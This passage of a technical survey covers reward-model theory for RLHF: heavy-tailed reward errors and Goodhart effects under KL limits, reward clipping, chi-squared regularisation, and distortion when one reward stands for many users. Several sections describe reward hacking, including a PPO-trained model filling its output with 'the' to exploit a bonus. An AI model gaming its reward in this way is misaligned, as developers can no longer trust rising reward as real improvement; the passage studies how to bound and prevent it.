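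If a fraction p of responses pass a threshold, keeping only those responses gives a distribution whose KL divergence from the original is ln(1/p), which grows as the threshold rises. These results therefore describe what happens as the KL budget grows, whereas the theorem about heavy-tailed rewards holds even when the budget is close to zero.

### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia model's rewards for random tokens and Starling's rewards for Llama's texts looked approximately normal. Starling's rewards for random tokens were harder to classify because one plot had an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, while the Hill estimator,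 which measures how slowly a tail falls from its largest values, was consistent with a light one.

Samples of this size give little information about responses rarer than one in 30,000, so the researchers also searched directly for token sequences with high Starling rewards. The sequences they found had only modest rewards and were extremely unlikely under Llama, with a log-probability of about −1,340 for the best one. Producing this sequence 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.026. With the same divergence, a policy could instead produce only the best-scoring 1 in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary responses, which would raise the average reward far more.

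This is reasonable evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, but the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. It also measured rewards rather than errors, and light-tailed rewards only suggest that the errors are light-tailed. Reward hacking can still occur when tails are light. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising small reward models eventually lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this most likely happens because errors and quality are statistically dependent.

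Their demonstrations of the failure use errors that they made heavy-tailed on purpose. One is a synthetic test of best-of-N sampling, which draws N candidates and keeps the one with the highest reward. Quality rose steadily with N when errors were normal. With lognormal or Student's t errors, quality peaked at an N of around 100 to 1,000 and then fell in five of six settings. The KL divergence of best-of-N is ln N − (N − 1)/N if there are no ties, so the decline began at roughly 3.6 to 5.9 nats. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which over-optimising an imperfect reward with methods such as best-of-N must lower true quality.

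In another test, Kwa and colleagues trained Pythia 1B with PPO and did not clip rewards. The learned reward was a reward model's score, treated as the true utility, plus a heavy-tailed bonus for the number of times the word "the" appeared. The training software adjusted the KL penalty to target a divergence of 0.5. The model first wrote sensible text that used "the" slightly too often, then filled its responses with the word as the learned reward passed one billion. They state that reward clipping would prevent this, but they do not report a clipped run.

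More recent work has not shown that heavy tails are common in practice. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Kwa and colleagues for heavy-tailed reward scores in RLHF, but Kwa and colleagues found mostly light tails. Its own RLHF experiments either make the rewards heavy-tailed artificially or attack the reward model by searching over tokens. Such attacks are relevant because reinforcement learning also searches for high-scoring text, but they do not measure how often ordinary training encounters a heavy tail.

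### What bounded errors guarantee

A cap makes it unnecessary to know the shape of the tail. Let g(y) be the clipped reward of a response minus its true utility, with utility expressed on the same scale as the reward. Let D be the difference between the largest and smallest values of g. The inequality for E[r(y)] above also holds with g in place of r, so for any policy within the budget,

E_π[g] ≤ λτ + λ · ln Z,

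where Z is now the average of exp(g/λ) under the reference policy. Let m be the average of g under the reference policy. Since a quantity with range D has a variance of at most D²/4, ln Z is at most m/λ + D²/(8λ²). Substituting this gives

E_π[g] − m ≤ λτ + D²/(8λ).

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = D/√(8τ), where it equals D · √(τ/2). This is a form of Pinsker's inequality. It needs no assumption about independence or about how training reaches the policy, and it gives a lower limit on the true improvement:

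gain in true utility ≥ gain in clipped reward − D · √(τ/2).

With a budget of 0.02 nats, the second term is a tenth of D. If D is 10 and the clipped reward has risen by 1.5, true utility has risen by at least 0.5. Without a bound on the reward, D can be infinite, so the inequality guarantees nothing at any positive budget.

At τ = 2, the bound D · √(τ/2) reaches D and becomes uninformative, since the average of g can never rise by more than its range. The guarantee of an improvement can vanish at a smaller τ. If the clipped reward and the utility both span a width of C, D can be as large as 2C. The error bound is then at least C once τ reaches 0.5, and the clipped reward can rise by at most C. At Ziegler and colleagues' 8 nats, the bound is 2D.

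A better proof would not help much, because a KL limit of 2 nats still lets the policy choose only from any set of responses with a combined reference probability of 13.5%. If g takes its largest value on that set and its smallest value everywhere else, its average rises by 86.5% of D. With a limit of 8 nats, the average can rise by almost all of D.

The bound is much too loose when errors are rare. In the opening example, the capped error has a range of 5, so the bound at 1 nat is 3.5, but the mistake adds only 0.48. If only responses with a combined reference probability of q have errors, their probability after training cannot exceed (τ + ln 2)/ln(1/q). Multiplying this by the largest capped error gives a limit on the total damage, which goes to zero as q does, at any fixed budget. A cap and a KL limit together therefore protect well against extremely rare errors of any size, but poorly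 against errors that occur once in a thousand responses.

The cap must apply to the reward of each response. Kwa and colleagues point out that if a developer instead applies a sigmoid to the policy's average reward and subtracts a KL penalty, near-optimal policies provide almost no more utility than the reference policy when reward errors are heavy-tailed. Rare hacks push the average into the flat part of the sigmoid while adding almost nothing to the KL penalty, and the penalty then keeps the policy near the reference policy.

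A one-sided cap also leaves D unbounded, because mistakenly low rewards can still be arbitrarily low. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses have a reward of −1,000 by mistake, and the rest have a reward of 0. Avoiding the mistakenly penalized responses uses 0.01 nats of KL divergence and raises the average reward by 10 with no gain in quality. The harm to users may be small, but the rise in learned reward is no longer evidence of improvement.

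### Ties at the ceiling

A cap does not help distinguish bad responses from good ones when both reach it. Suppose that 1% of the reference policy's responses are excellent (true utility 1), 4% are reward hacks (utility 0), and 95% are ordinary (utility 0.5). The reward model gives 6 to excellent responses, 9 to hacks and 0 to ordinary ones, and the developer caps rewards at 5. Excellent responses and hacks are now tied, so they keep their original ratio of one to four. With a KL limit of 3 nats, the policy can move all its probability onto these two groups. This maximizes the expected clipped reward but lowers expected utility from 0.485 to 0.20.

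The cap still helps in this case. With raw rewards and λ = 1, only about 1% of the responses in the two groups would be excellent, compared with 20% under the cap. But if the reward model had given 9 to excellent responses and 6 to hacks, 83% of the responses in the two groups would have been excellent with raw rewards, and the same cap would have reduced this to 20%. A cap discards the reward model's ranking of the responses that score above it, so it helps only if that ranking is wrong more often or more severely than it is right.

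The number of responses that reach the ceiling therefore matters as much as the ceiling's height. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) measures how rewards that already lie between 0 and 1 cluster near 1. It models the probability that a reward is within u of the ceiling as roughly u^(1/κ), and estimates κ separately for each prompt. If the relation is exact, 1% of responses score within 0.01 of the ceiling when κ = 1, and 10% do when κ = 2. When κ = 2, the reward is thus of little use for choosing among the top tenth of responses.

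Clipping can also introduce an error into an accurate reward. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose profits really are heavy-tailed. If the developer clips its rewards, the agent has no incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. This problem does not arise for utilities between 0 and 1 if the clipping interval is wide enough.

### Limiting the chi-squared divergence instead

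A rival remedy is to leave the reward alone and use a stricter measure of distance from the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y) − 1.

Raising one response from probability q to p now requires a chi-squared divergence of at least (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)). For the worthless one-in-a-million response to reach 9.5%, that is about 9,000. A fair comparison sets each limit just high enough for the policy to produce only the better half of the reference policy's responses, which requires 0.69 nats of KL or a chi-squared divergence of 1. The worthless response can then reach 6.8% under the KL limit but only 0.1% under the chi-squared limit.

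*Correlated Proxies* explains the difference through the log-ratio ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)). For responses that have become much more likely, the KL penalty grows in proportion to this log-ratio, while the chi-squared penalty grows exponentially with it. The paper also proves a guarantee that requires no cap. Let ρ be the correlation between the learned and true rewards under the reference policy, and measure each reward's gain in units of its standard deviation there. If ρ is positive, then

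true gain ≥ (learned gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)) / ρ.

The inequality follows from writing the standardised learned reward as ρ times the standardised true reward plus a remainder, which has variance 1 − ρ² under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the remainder's average by at most its standard deviation under the reference policy times √χ². The guarantee depends on the error's variance rather than its range, so it covers heavy-tailed errors with finite variance.

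With a correlation ρ of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, a learned gain of 0.9 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. The result also suggests maximising the learned reward minus a multiple of √χ². Staying at the reference policy gives a guaranteed gain of zero, so the best policy under this objective cannot have a lower true reward than the reference policy, though the theorem does not guarantee a higher one. Choosing the right multiple requires knowing ρ, which takes measurements of the true reward.

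The guarantee, like the KL bound, weakens quickly with distance. A policy with a KL divergence of 8 nats has a chi-squared divergence of at least e^8 − 1, or about 2,980. With a correlation of 0.8, the learned reward would have to rise by 33 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement. To guarantee improvement from a learned gain of one standard deviation, a developer must keep the chi-squared divergence below 2.8, which allows at most 1.3 nats of KL.

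In an RLHF experiment, *Correlated Proxies* used a larger reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the learned reward. The reference policy had a true reward of 16.37, and training without regularisation reduced it to 9.16. At the best penalty weight for each method, the median true reward over five runs was 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty. The standard deviation was also lower with chi-squared, at 0.07 compared with 0.27 for KL. Chi-squared therefore did slightly better, but a well-chosen KL penalty also prevented the large drop in true reward.

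*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) combines a KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty in χPO, a variant of direct preference optimisation. If rewards lie between 0 and R and the combined penalty has weight λ, a response's probability can grow by a factor of at most about 1 + R/λ. For R = 5 and λ = 0.05, this limit is about 101, compared with 2.7 × 10^43 under a KL penalty alone.

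One of their examples shows why a cap cannot replace a stricter divergence. All rewards lie between 0 and 1, and there are n comparisons. The reference policy produces four responses with the following probabilities.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare, good | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| Rare, bad | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| Common, bad | the rest | 0 | 0 |

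The two rare responses may never appear in the data, and the fit can then confuse them. For n = 1,000 and λ = 0.05, the optimal policy under the KL penalty gives the rare bad response 96% of the time. Under the combined penalty, it gives the rare bad response about 0.5% of the time and otherwise almost always gives the baseline response. Capping rewards at 1 would change nothing. A heavier KL penalty, with λ = 0.15, would reduce the rare bad response to 2.6%, but Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to prove that in some cases no KL weight works well.

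Their main theorem guarantees that χPO competes with every policy that the data cover well. The number of comparisons needed to come within ε of a given policy grows in proportion to (1 + χ²)/ε², where χ² is that policy's divergence from the reference policy. The theorem assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that true rewards are bounded, and that the policy class includes the optimal policy. The error bound also contains a factor of e^(2R), which is about 22,000 for R = 5. χPO still clips the reward differences implied by the policy at ±2R.

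Even when the rewards are right, a strict limit holds back rare good responses as much as rare bad ones. With a chi-squared budget of 1, an excellent one-in-a-million response can also reach a probability of only 0.1%. To get the best rate in their theorem, Huang and colleagues need a penalty weight that depends on how well the data cover the policy they want to match, and they say it is unclear how to choose that weight from data.

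Zhang and colleagues extend the idea to the Rényi divergences, which approach KL as the order approaches 1 and equal ln(1 + χ²) at order 2. They prove that, for a class of heavy-tailed rewards, limiting a Rényi divergence of order above 1 keeps the expected reward finite where a KL limit does not. In their experiments, higher orders reduced extreme rewards and improved the agreement between the learned reward and a separate "gold" reward. Such alternatives have not displaced KL in practice. Lambert writes that many other forms of regularisation have appeared in the literature but disappeared in the next generation of models from the same line of research.

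The guarantee for χPO also requires people to have compared responses drawn from the reference policy. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) gives an example in which the comparisons come from elsewhere, as when developers reuse a dataset built from other models' responses. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a poor response can win its only comparison by chance, as in the three-option example by Zhu and colleagues. With a probability of at least 10%, direct preference optimisation loses more than 0.15 in true reward relative to the best available policy, whatever the penalty weight. The same is true of χPO at any weight up to 1/3. Staying close to the reference policy does not prevent the loss, because the reference policy can produce the poor response often even though people have hardly ever judged it.

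## Distortion: what is lost when one reward stands for many users

Gölz and colleagues study an error that comes from disagreement between users. RLHF fits a single reward to everyone's choices, and that reward can favour responses that are worth little to users on average. This can happen even with unlimited data and an exact fit, whereas more comparisons would eventually correct a reward that rests on one lucky win. Distortion measures how much average utility a method can lose because users disagree.

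### The definition

Each user has their own utilities, between 0 and 1, and chooses between two responses by the Bradley–Terry formula applied to those utilities. All users share the same preference sharpness β. Write U(y) for the average of u(y) over all users, and U(π) for the average of U(y) over the responses that a policy π produces. A method sees only the comparisons, the reference policy and the KL budget τ, and it must return a policy within that budget. For a given population of users, consider the ratio

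(highest U(π) of any policy with KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ τ) / (U of the method's policy)

as the number of comparisons goes to infinity. The method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take over all populations, reference policies and budgets. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get half of what they could have had.

The benchmark policy is chosen with full knowledge of the utilities but must stay within the same KL budget, so a method is not penalized for missing gains that the budget rules out. Gölz and colleagues considered a different benchmark, the best policy that is no further from the reference than the method's own output. They rejected it because a method that always returned the reference policy would then score a perfect 1.

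Because distortion is a ratio, it depends on what counts as zero utility. If every user values every response at 0.5 or more, no policy can have a distortion above 2. A distortion of 10 is possible only if the method's own policy gives users an average utility of 0.1 or less.

### Why comparisons do not reveal average utility

Suppose people compare only two responses, x and y, and β = 10. In one population, 31.6% of users value x at 1 and y at 0, while the other 68.4% value x at 0 and y at 0.1. Users in the first group almost always pick x. Those in the second pick x 27% of the time, because they prefer y only slightly. Overall, x wins half of its comparisons, although its average utility is 0.316 and y's is 0.068.

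Swapping the labels gives a second population, in which y is the response with the devoted minority and still wins half of the comparisons. In a third population, where everybody is indifferent, each response also wins half. If each user gives one comparison, the data from all three populations are fair coin flips, so no amount of data can distinguish them. A method that picks x is right in the first population but gets only about a fifth of the available utility in the second.

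The shape of the sigmoid causes this distortion. A utility gap of 1 moves a user's choice probability from 50% to almost 100%, and a gap of 0.1 moves it to 73%. The first gap is ten times as large but affects the win rate only about twice as much, so many weak preferences can cancel a few strong ones. If choice probabilities rose linearly with the utility gap, we could calculate the difference in average utility exactly from win rates. Halpern and colleagues note that with any other relationship, we cannot reliably identify the better response from win rates, even when there are only two responses.

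Sharper choices therefore make the problem worse. With β = 1, a gap of 1 moves the choice probability by 23 percentage points and a gap of 0.1 moves it by 2.5, so the shift is nearly proportional to the gap. As β grows, every preference produces a near-certain choice, and the comparisons no longer show how strongly anyone feels. In that limit the problem becomes the classic one in voting theory, where the distortion of even the best randomised rules grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options. Noise in people's choices therefore carries information about the strength of their preferences, though extracting it takes many more comparisons when β is small.

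If a single user repeated each comparison many times, a method could choose perfectly for that user. But preference data contain a few choices from each of many people, and Gölz and colleagues do not assume that a method can sort those people into types.

### A lower bound for every method

With two responses, a method can limit the damage by choosing at random. In the example it would get an average utility of 0.192, for a ratio of 1.64. Gölz and colleagues make guessing useless by adding responses. One response, a, has a minority of devoted users who value it at 1 and everything else at 0. The majority value a at 0 and every other response at a small number ε. The size of the minority is

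(σ(βε) − 1/2) / (σ(β) + σ(βε) − 1),

which makes every response win half of its comparisons against every other. The data are again coin flips, so no method can pick out a. Whatever rule it follows, there is some labelling of the responses under which it chooses a with a probability of at most one in m, where m is the number of responses.

For β = 10, ε = 0.1 and 100 responses, the best that guessing can guarantee is a ratio of about 4.5. As m grows and ε shrinks, the ratio approaches

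F(β) = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is 5.00 for β = 10. With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below F(β). The construction involves no KL limit, but a budget large enough to permit every policy is one of the cases that distortion covers, so the bound holds for alignment methods too.

The restriction to one comparison per user matters because a second comparison can reveal which response is *a*. Suppose that each user in the 100-response example compares the same response with two others and makes the two choices independently. About 37% of users would choose *a* both times, compared with 25% for any other response. Methods that use only the total wins for each pair discard this information. For two or more comparisons per user, Gölz and colleagues prove the same lower bound for any method that gives a probability of at most 1/*m* to a Condorcet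 loser, a response that loses the majority comparison against every other. They shift the utilities very slightly so that *a* becomes a Condorcet loser while still having by far the highest average utility. Their condition seems reasonable, and the common methods satisfy it.

Collecting more information from each person could therefore lower the bound. Halpern and colleagues survey work showing that, under mild conditions on the structure of preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the distribution of user types. Best-of-three choices can also recover it in some models, and how long someone takes to answer carries information about how strongly they feel.

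### Bounding win rates by linear functions

F(β) also appears as an upper bound, because of a lemma that replaces the sigmoid with straight lines. Let p(x, y) be the share of comparisons between x and y that x wins, averaged over users, and let

ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β.

Then for any two responses

β · (ℓ · U(x) − U(y)/4) ≤ p(x, y) − 1/2 ≤ β · (U(x)/4 − ℓ · U(y)).

To prove the right-hand inequality for a single user, let d = u(x) − u(y). If d is positive, the sigmoid lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope 1/4, so σ(βd) − 1/2 is at most βd/4. If d is negative, the sigmoid lies below the straight line between its values at −β and zero, which has slope ℓ, so σ(βd) − 1/2 is at most βℓd. Since ℓ is never more than 1/4 and utilities are never negative, both expressions are at most β · (u(x)/4 − ℓ · u(y)). This bound is linear in the utilities, so averaging it over users replaces each utility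 with its average. Swapping x and y gives the left-hand inequality.

For β = 10, the lemma gives p(x, y) − 1/2 ≤ 2.5 · U(x) − 0.5 · U(y). If x wins at least half of its comparisons against y, the right-hand side cannot be negative, so U(x) is at least U(y)/5. In general, a response that wins at least half of its comparisons against another has at least 1/F(β) of the other's average utility, because F(β) = 1/(4ℓ).

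### Nash learning from human feedback

The lemma suggests looking for a policy that no permitted rival beats. Such a policy always exists if it can mix responses, but a single response may not have this property, because majorities can form a cycle: most people may prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, searches for such a mixture directly, without fitting a reward model. It treats alignment as a game in which two players each choose a policy within the KL budget. A player's payoff is the probability that people prefer the response from that player's policy to the response from the opponent's, minus the probability of the reverse. NLHF returns an equilibrium policy. Without a KL limit, this is an old voting rule called maximal lotteries.

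The game is symmetric and one player's gain is the other's loss, so its value is zero. The equilibrium policy therefore wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any policy within the budget. One of those policies is the benchmark π*, which has the highest average utility that the budget allows. Applying the lemma to responses drawn from the two policies gives

0 ≤ β · (U(π_NLHF)/4 − ℓ · U(π*)),

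so U(π*)/U(π_NLHF) is at most F(β). This equals the lower bound, so no method can improve on NLHF's worst case when each user gives one comparison.

Gölz and colleagues illustrate the size of the bound by supposing that, 1% of the time, a user picks a response they value at 0 over one they value at 1. Then β = ln 99, or about 4.60, and F(β) is about 2.34. They call this bound quite reasonable for a worst case, but it still allows users to lose more than half of the average utility they could have had.

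The proof holds for any comparison distribution, reference policy and budget. The only property of the KL limit it uses is that the permitted policies form a closed convex set, so it would also work with a chi-squared limit. For the penalty form, the trained policy is guaranteed at least 1/F(β) of the average utility of any policy that is no further from the reference than it is.

The finite-data version is much weaker. Its error term shrinks with the number of comparisons n only once n is much larger than 1/μ_min², where μ_min is the probability of the response that people see least often. With 1,000 equally likely responses, that means many more than a million comparisons for a single prompt.

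In practice, developers usually approximate the equilibrium by self-play, in which the policy trains against its own earlier versions. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) bounds the loss from this approximation. If some permitted policy still beats the trained one by a margin of e (win rate minus loss rate), the guaranteed utility falls by at most a further 2e/β. For example, if β = 4.60 and the permitted policy wins 55% to 45%, the further loss is at most about 0.04.

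### The same guarantee for every group

A policy can do well on average and still serve one group badly. Brodkey and colleagues therefore let the policy depend on information about the user, such as age or stated expertise, and ask for a guarantee within each group. If the groups don't overlap, a developer can run NLHF separately on each one. If K groups overlap, splitting the population by every combination of memberships can create up to 2^K separate problems, each with little data.

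Their method, GLHF, keeps one candidate policy per group. It serves each user a weighted mixture of the policies for the groups they belong to, then updates all of those policies after that user's single comparison. Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the distortion bound approaches F(β) in all groups at once, measured against each group's own best fixed policy. The number of comparisons needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and in inverse proportion to the share of users in the smallest group. The factor F(β) can't be improved for groups either, because group membership may be unrelated to preferences, in which case knowing the groups doesn't help.

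When membership is informative, the guarantee can be far better than F(β). Let s be the average utility a group's members would get if each received their personal favourite, minus the average they get from the best single permitted policy. With enough data, the group loses at most (F(β) − 1) · s relative to that policy. For example, if β = 4.60, the best policy gives an average utility of 0.80, and personal favourites would give 0.85, then the loss is at most 0.07 and the distortion is at most 1.09. The inequality also applies to ordinary NLHF, with the whole population treated as one group, which suggests that a figure like 2.34 is too pessimistic where people mostly agree.

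Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They gave the learner one comparison per person, simulated from the ratings, but not the ratings themselves, and used held-out ratings to measure utility in six overlapping groups. The average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08 for GLHF and 1.28 for NLHF. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, so NLHF was worse for its worst-off group than no training, even though it raised average utility across everyone. These runs used noiseless choices, for which F(β) is infinite and the theory gives no guarantee. With β = 4, the distortion was 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for NLHF.

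In a second test, a language model played different personas and rated six answers to one question. The distortion was 1.07 for GLHF and 1.36 for NLHF. Both studies are small, and the coffee groups were partly a matter of judgement, but the distortions they measured were well below the worst case. Neither study included RLHF.

### RLHF as a Borda count

RLHF does not play the game between policies. It fits one reward to all users, and with enough data that reward has a simple meaning. Setting the derivative of the likelihood to zero gives, for every response y,

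Σ μ(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ μ(z) · p(y, z),

where both sums run over all responses z. The right-hand side is the probability that y beats a response drawn from the comparison distribution μ. Voting theorists call it the Borda score. The left-hand side rises with r(y) and is the same function of r(y) for every response, so the fitted reward ranks responses in the order of their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Zermelo. They point out that a Borda count favours responses that are broadly acceptable over those that some people love and others dislike.

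Without a KL limit, RLHF puts all its probability on the response with the highest Borda score, which we can call w. The μ-weighted average of all Borda scores is 1/2, so w scores at least 1/2, and by the lemma U(μ) is at most F(β) · U(w). Let x* be the response with the highest average utility. Because w scores at least as well as x*, two more uses of the lemma give

F(β) · U(w) + (F(β) − 1) · U(μ) ≥ U(x*).

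Replacing U(μ) with its upper bound shows that U(x*)/U(w) is at most F(β)², which grows like β²/4. Gölz and colleagues also prove that RLHF's distortion is always above F(β) and is at least about β when β is large, so the true value lies between these lower bounds and the upper bound. Direct preference optimisation has the same distortion because it returns the same policies in this setting.

| β | NLHF | RLHF without a KL limit, at least | RLHF without a KL limit, at most |
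|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 4.60 | 2.34 | 3.15 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

The lower bound for RLHF comes from comparisons that nearly always involve the same opponent. In this example, β = 10 and there are three responses, with the following users.

| Share of users | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.76% | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
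| 4.31% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 90.93% | 0 | 0 | 0.0101 |

If μ gives b a probability of 99.5% and splits the rest equally, the Borda scores depend almost entirely on how each response does against b. Response a ties with b, and c beats b 50.02% of the time. RLHF therefore chooses c, whose average utility is 0.0096, over a, whose average utility is 0.076. Much of this happens because b's devoted users value a at 0.7 but nearly always vote for b over a, so a's Borda score barely reflects that it is their second choice.

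### Exponential distortion under a KL limit

A KL limit can make RLHF's distortion much worse, even though it rules out extreme policies. Gölz and colleagues prove that under such a limit the distortion can grow exponentially in β, and they use an example with three responses to explain why. The numbers below are for β = 10.

| Share of users | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
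| 99.98% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.02% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average utilities are about 0.1 for a, 0.0002 for b and 1 for c, so a is worth 500 times as much as b. a beats b in 73% of direct comparisons. But suppose nearly all comparisons involve c, with a and b each making up one in a million of the responses that people see. The rewards of a and b then depend on how often each beats c.

Response a beats c with probability 0.9998 · σ(−9) + 0.0002 · σ(0), which is 0.000223. Response b beats c with probability 0.9998 · σ(−10) + 0.0002 · σ(10), which is 0.000245. Almost everyone prefers c to both, and the sigmoid is nearly flat in that range, so a's small advantage over b among ordinary users adds only 0.00008 to its win rate. Only one in 5,000 users strongly prefers b, but these users choose b over c almost every time, which adds 0.0002 to b's win rate. The fitted reward is close to the log-odds of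 these win rates, so r(a) is about 8.41 below r(c) and r(b) is about 8.31 below it, which puts b roughly 0.09 above a.

No reward could match all three win rates. Maximum likelihood gives up accuracy on a and b, which people rarely compare, to fit the pairs they compare often. This would do no harm without a KL limit, because RLHF would choose c, the best response for users.

Suppose the reference policy produces a and b about half the time each and c almost never, and the KL budget is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. This budget is enough to move all the probability onto either a or b, but not enough to produce c often. RLHF therefore has to choose between a and b, which it ranks in the wrong order. How bad the result is depends on how rare c is.

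| Reference probability of c | π(a) | π(b) | π(c) | Best possible utility divided by RLHF's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−10) | 43% | 47% | 10% | 1.08 |
| e^(−100) | 25% | 74% | 0.6% | 3.2 |
| e^(−300) | 3.6% | 96% | 0.05% | 23 |
| e^(−1000) | 0.001% | almost 100% | almost 0 | 496 |

The reward gap between c and the others is almost 90 times the gap between a and b. RLHF therefore uses most of its divergence budget to produce c, which is good for users, unless c is too rare to be worth the divergence. The small mistake about a and b decides the outcome only in that case. In the last row, NLHF would almost always produce a, because a beats b in a direct comparison.

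One long text can plausibly have a reference probability of e^(−1000), since that is the probability of a 1,000-token response with an average log-probability of −1 nat per token. It is hard to imagine such a text also appearing in nearly every comparison. The result proves that no bound better than exponential can hold for RLHF in general, and shows that a huge mismatch between μ and π_ref is responsible. It gives little reason to expect a ratio of 500 in practice.

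The ratio also makes the loss look larger than it is. Users get a utility of 0.0002 when they could have had 0.1, so they lose about a tenth of the utility scale. In the general construction, a gives users a utility of about 1/β, so the absolute loss shrinks as β increases, even though the ratio grows rapidly.

In the full proof, Gölz and colleagues make μ uniform and produce the skew by replacing c with at least 4e^β identical copies, about 88,000 for β = 10. This form is easier to believe because sets of sampled responses do contain many paraphrases of one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe how near-duplicates shift the rewards of unrelated responses, and they report a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that gives less weight to responses in crowded regions. However, the copies of c would still have to be extremely unlikely under the reference policy, even taken together.

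### Comparison pairs that are not independent

In the basic model, the two responses in a comparison are independent draws from μ. If the choice of one can depend on the other, RLHF's distortion is unbounded for any β, even without a KL limit. The proof uses a chain of responses in which each one narrowly beats the one before it but has a lower average utility. Users are of three equally common types. At every step, the type that values the current response most gets no utility from the next one, and the other two types gain a little. The chain begins as follows for β = 5.

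| Response | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average utility | Wins against the previous response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.333 | |
| 2 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.325 | 50.9% |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.305 | 52.3% |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.265 | 55.0% |

If people almost always compare neighbours in the chain, the fitted reward rises at every step and RLHF chooses the last response. Average utility falls towards zero as the chain gets longer, so the ratio grows without limit. If the two responses in each pair were drawn independently, people would also compare responses that are far apart in the chain, and the Borda bound of F(β)² would apply. NLHF keeps its bound of F(β) for any distribution of pairs, as long as every pair is sometimes compared.

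Gölz and colleagues connect this result to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting the same Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. The site shows new and highly ranked models more often, so its pairs are not independent draws. Its ranking can therefore depend on which models the site pairs, though this does not show that the ranking is wrong, since the chain was constructed very deliberately.

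### The case that remained open

Both of the worst results for RLHF rely on an unusual choice of comparisons. Gölz and colleagues leave open the most natural case, where the two responses are independent draws from the reference policy, so that μ = π_ref. The three-response example no longer works in this case, because c cannot appear in nearly all the comparisons if the reference policy almost never produces it. Their only bound for this case is the lower bound of about β, which still holds because a large enough budget makes the reference policy irrelevant.

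An upper bound is hard to prove under a KL limit because the policy depends on how far apart the rewards are as well as on their ranking. In the earlier example, the gap of 8.3 between b and c outweighed the gap of 0.09 between a and b. The Borda argument works without a KL limit because only the top response matters in that case. Clipping restricts the size of the gaps between rewards, and Oko and colleagues study the problem for RLHF with clipped rewards.

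## What is proved about distortion when rewards are clipped

Oko and colleagues relate the distortion of RLHF with clipped rewards to the mismatch B between μ, the distribution of responses that people compare, and the reference policy π_ref. B is an upper bound on ln(μ(y)/π_ref(y)) for every response y. If people see some response a thousand times as often as the reference policy would produce it, B is at least 6.9. Under the Bradley–Terry model, and in what they call a representative regime of KL strength, the worst-case distortion is of order β · B, up to logarithmic factors. They prove both an upper and a lower bound of this order.

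When μ = π_ref, a case Gölz and colleagues had left open, the distortion is of order β. No method can guarantee less than F(β), which is about β/2 for large β, so RLHF is optimal in this case up to a constant factor. That factor is at least 2 if the clipping interval is wide enough to leave the rewards unchanged, because Gölz and colleagues' lower bound for RLHF is about β. The smallest valid B here is zero, but the distortion cannot be zero, so the formula β · B makes sense only if we count B as at least some constant.

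If the result for μ = π_ref also covered a vanishing KL penalty, it would imply that RLHF's distortion without a KL limit is of order β, whereas the upper bound that Gölz and colleagues prove grows like β²/4. Without a KL limit and without ties at the cap, the reference policy doesn't affect the outcome, so we could treat any comparison distribution as equal to π_ref.

The paper's abstract does not specify the clipping interval or which KL strengths count as representative, and it gives no result for raw rewards. It states that the exponential loss is a consequence of mismatch, not a fundamental property of RLHF. In a lay summary, Oko and colleagues describe the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, and they see their results as theoretical support for using RLHF. Other researchers are more pessimistic. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) write in *Algorithmic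 Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that RLHF has "poor social choice guarantees", and they cite Gölz and colleagues, among others, for RLHF's undesirable properties. Which view fits a given training run depends largely on the size of B.

### How large the mismatch can be

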